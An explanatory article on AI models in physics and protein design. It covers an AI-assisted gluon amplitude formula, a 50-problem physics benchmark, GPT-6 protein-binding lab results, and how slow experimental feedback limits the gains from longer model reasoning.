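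The proof starts from a recursion, a rule that builds larger amplitudes from smaller pieces. For six gluons, it adds up the 16 ways of cutting the ordered list of five plus gluons into consecutive blocks. The proof shows that any block of two or more gluons contributes zero, so only the cut into single gluons remains.

The reason is that any row of numbers that aren't all equal can be cut at a place where the next number is higher than the one before it and the right-hand average is higher than the left-hand average, or where both are lower. If we cut the row 3, 1, 2 after the 3, the next number, 1, is lower than 3, and the average falls from 3 on the left to 1.5 on the right. A block of two or more gluons always has such a cut, which makes one factor in the block's contribution zero.

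Once the recursion is established, the argument is about a page long, so most of the 12-hour run was probably spent looking for an argument rather than writing one out.

The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and several other conditions that any correct answer must meet. One is Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that as the last gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude for n gluons becomes the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times a known factor. In the new formula, that factor is the last one in the product.

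The human researchers had suspected that the textbooks were too hasty, worked through the cases and posed a question precise enough for a model to answer. Strominger didn't know how much time the models had saved. He said his group might have found a trick the next day, or "maybe we'd have never gotten it." Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, had long felt that computers might take over the fiddly search for simple formulas.

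Anthropic (2026) called the result new but asked how far the method would generalize. A partial answer came within three weeks, when researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which turns a sum over tree-shaped networks into a determinant, and also drafted the paper. Much of the time between the two papers went into checking and writing.

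So the idea worked on a second problem, which is one of the signs of understanding. But people chose that problem, and the model received the earlier result as text.

### Fifty calculations for $116

Lupsasca called the gluon formula the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) stated that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. The two statements are compatible because physicists had set up the gluon problem and worked out the first cases.

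Chandra and his co-authors collected 50 research-level problems whose answers, as far as they knew, were not public. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighboring fields much longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right in a single run. The run cost $116, or $2.33 per problem.

In one problem, the agent has to find the Page time of a black string in four dimensions. The Page time is roughly when information starts to come out of an object like a black hole. A published paper solves the problem in five dimensions, and one of its authors took about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

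Long thinking contributed little to Astra's score. Astra generated about 920,000 tokens, or 18,000 per problem, which is an hour and a half of inner speech by the usual conversion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash generated 25 times as many tokens and solved only 27 problems. Astra also seems to have memorized much of the literature, since it still solved 46 problems without web search.

Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The only problem it never got right was an inverse problem, which none of the five agents solved. Physicists usually start with an equation and work out the curve it produces, but here the agents were given the curve and had to find an equation for it. The person who set the problem knew which equation the curve came from, and the intended answer stretches the wording of the question.

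Chandra and colleagues describe their collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Physicists reach such a calculation only late in a project, after someone has asked a question worth answering and turned it into something they can calculate. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. In the team's experience, agents aren't good at changing direction like this, and agents that have to invent problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The team couldn't put numbers on these impressions and accepts that others may disagree.

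Thinking longer more clearly helps with a hard calculation than with an open question, because an agent doing a calculation can test each step and knows what would count as an answer. With an open question, it may spend another ten hours on a version that nobody needed answered.

Chandra's group graded only final answers, and a correct number doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, requires derivations. The model has to derive a published result in 63 problems and work out what happens under changed conditions in 43. The remaining failures included missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of the theory, as well as bad algebra.

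### What the laboratory found out about 322 proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and many drugs work by binding to a protein. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins using general reasoning and code, a task previously done by specialized biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets in the main laboratory test.

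GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structure of each target. For IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells, the model proposed how a designed protein might interact with it. It then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Separate specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the designs to test.

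The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of the successes were for IL-17A, three were for IL-7Rα and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's article on a Japanese news site, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

All 322 designs had looked good enough on a computer to be worth making. Only laboratory tests could show that about nine in ten didn't detectably bind, and which ones did. Binding is also just an early step, because a drug has to avoid acting on other proteins, remain stable, have the right biological effect and be safe, and each of these needs further tests.

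The GPT-6 models did much better when they started with proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. In both cases, earlier experiments had settled the hardest question, whether a protein of roughly that shape binds to the target at all.

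It's hard to say whether 11% is a good result, because success depends so much on the target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialized model, reported 19%, and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reached 63.5% on one target. But an older collection of 3,532 designs for 13 targets, which Anthropic used in a protein study, contains 391 confirmed binders, also 11%. It's impressive for a general model to reach this range, even with specialized help.

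### Why slow feedback limits thinking time

A model that writes a proof in Lean can find a mistake almost immediately, but a model that designs a protein has to wait for a laboratory test. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports going from AI design to laboratory result in just under two weeks.

Suppose a project takes 20 rounds, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A person thinks for a week per round, and a model thinks for an hour:

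| Thinking per round | Each check takes a minute | Each experiment takes two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week (person) | 20 weeks | 60 weeks |
| One hour (model) | About 20 hours | About 40 weeks |

With the fast check, the model finishes more than 160 times faster than the person. With the slow experiment, it saves only a third of the time, and even a model that thought instantly would need 40 weeks. Running more experiments in parallel helps within a round but doesn't remove the wait between rounds.

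The model could keep thinking during the two weeks, but it couldn't check whether it was building on a mistake. If it has misjudged how a protein folds, every later design that relies on that judgment may share the error, and errors compound in biology as in any long task.

Biologists can score a protein design within minutes using programs that predict protein structures. But these programs make mistakes that more thinking doesn't correct. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's designs would bind, and that the program approves half of the good designs and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 designs, it approves 50 good ones and 999 bad ones, so fewer than 5% of the approved designs bind. If the model thinks ten times as long and produces a million designs, the program approves ten times as many, and still fewer than 5% of them bind.

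The model could use the larger supply of designs to set a stricter standard. This helps only as long as higher scores mean a better chance of binding. Past that point, the model is mostly finding designs that the program scores too highly. A model that writes proofs doesn't have this problem, because Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof.

### Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

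Better reasoning may reduce the number of experiments needed, even if it can't make each one faster. There is good evidence that better design does this. According to Anthropic, early protein design campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs, while recent methods need tens to hundreds. Chai Discovery tested at most 20 antibody designs per target and had a 16% success rate, more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods.

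We can use the formula for repeated attempts to calculate how much such a gain reduces the number of designs that need testing. If each design has a 16% chance of binding, 18 designs give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes about 1,900 designs. But the formula assumes that each design succeeds or fails independently, and a method that models a target incorrectly can fail on it many times in a row.

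But Chai's gain came from a better specialized model, so it isn't evidence that longer reasoning saves experiments. The closest evidence is Anthropic's study, which used the company's Claude Science system to compare two structure-prediction programs on the older collection of 3,532 designs. Combining the two programs' scores picked out binders better than any existing filter. So an AI system can use old measurements to avoid some new ones, although someone had to make the 3,532 proteins first.

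In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed proteins for 16 targets (also reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 2026). One target clumped together under the test conditions, so the laboratories got no usable measurements for any of its 120 designs, and more thought about those designs wouldn't have supplied them.

To measure what longer thinking contributes, researchers could have one model design the same number of proteins for the same targets in one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours, then test them all. If the success rate rose with the thinking time, hours of reasoning would be replacing some of the experiments.

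OpenAI has also tried the opposite approach, in which a model runs many more experiments and learns from the results. With the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a procedure for copying DNA, which became 79 times as efficient over several rounds. In a second project, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. That project took more than 36,000 experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* argues that in much of the life sciences "the bottleneck is iteration". Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the model doesn't deserve all the credit for the savings.

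The researchers chose a protein that glows green, which gives quick and clear feedback. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is usually a "hard-hard problem", because solutions are hard both to find and to verify. The results may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried twelve more, a common test detected only six of them, The Decoder reports, and the others would need further rounds of laboratory work.
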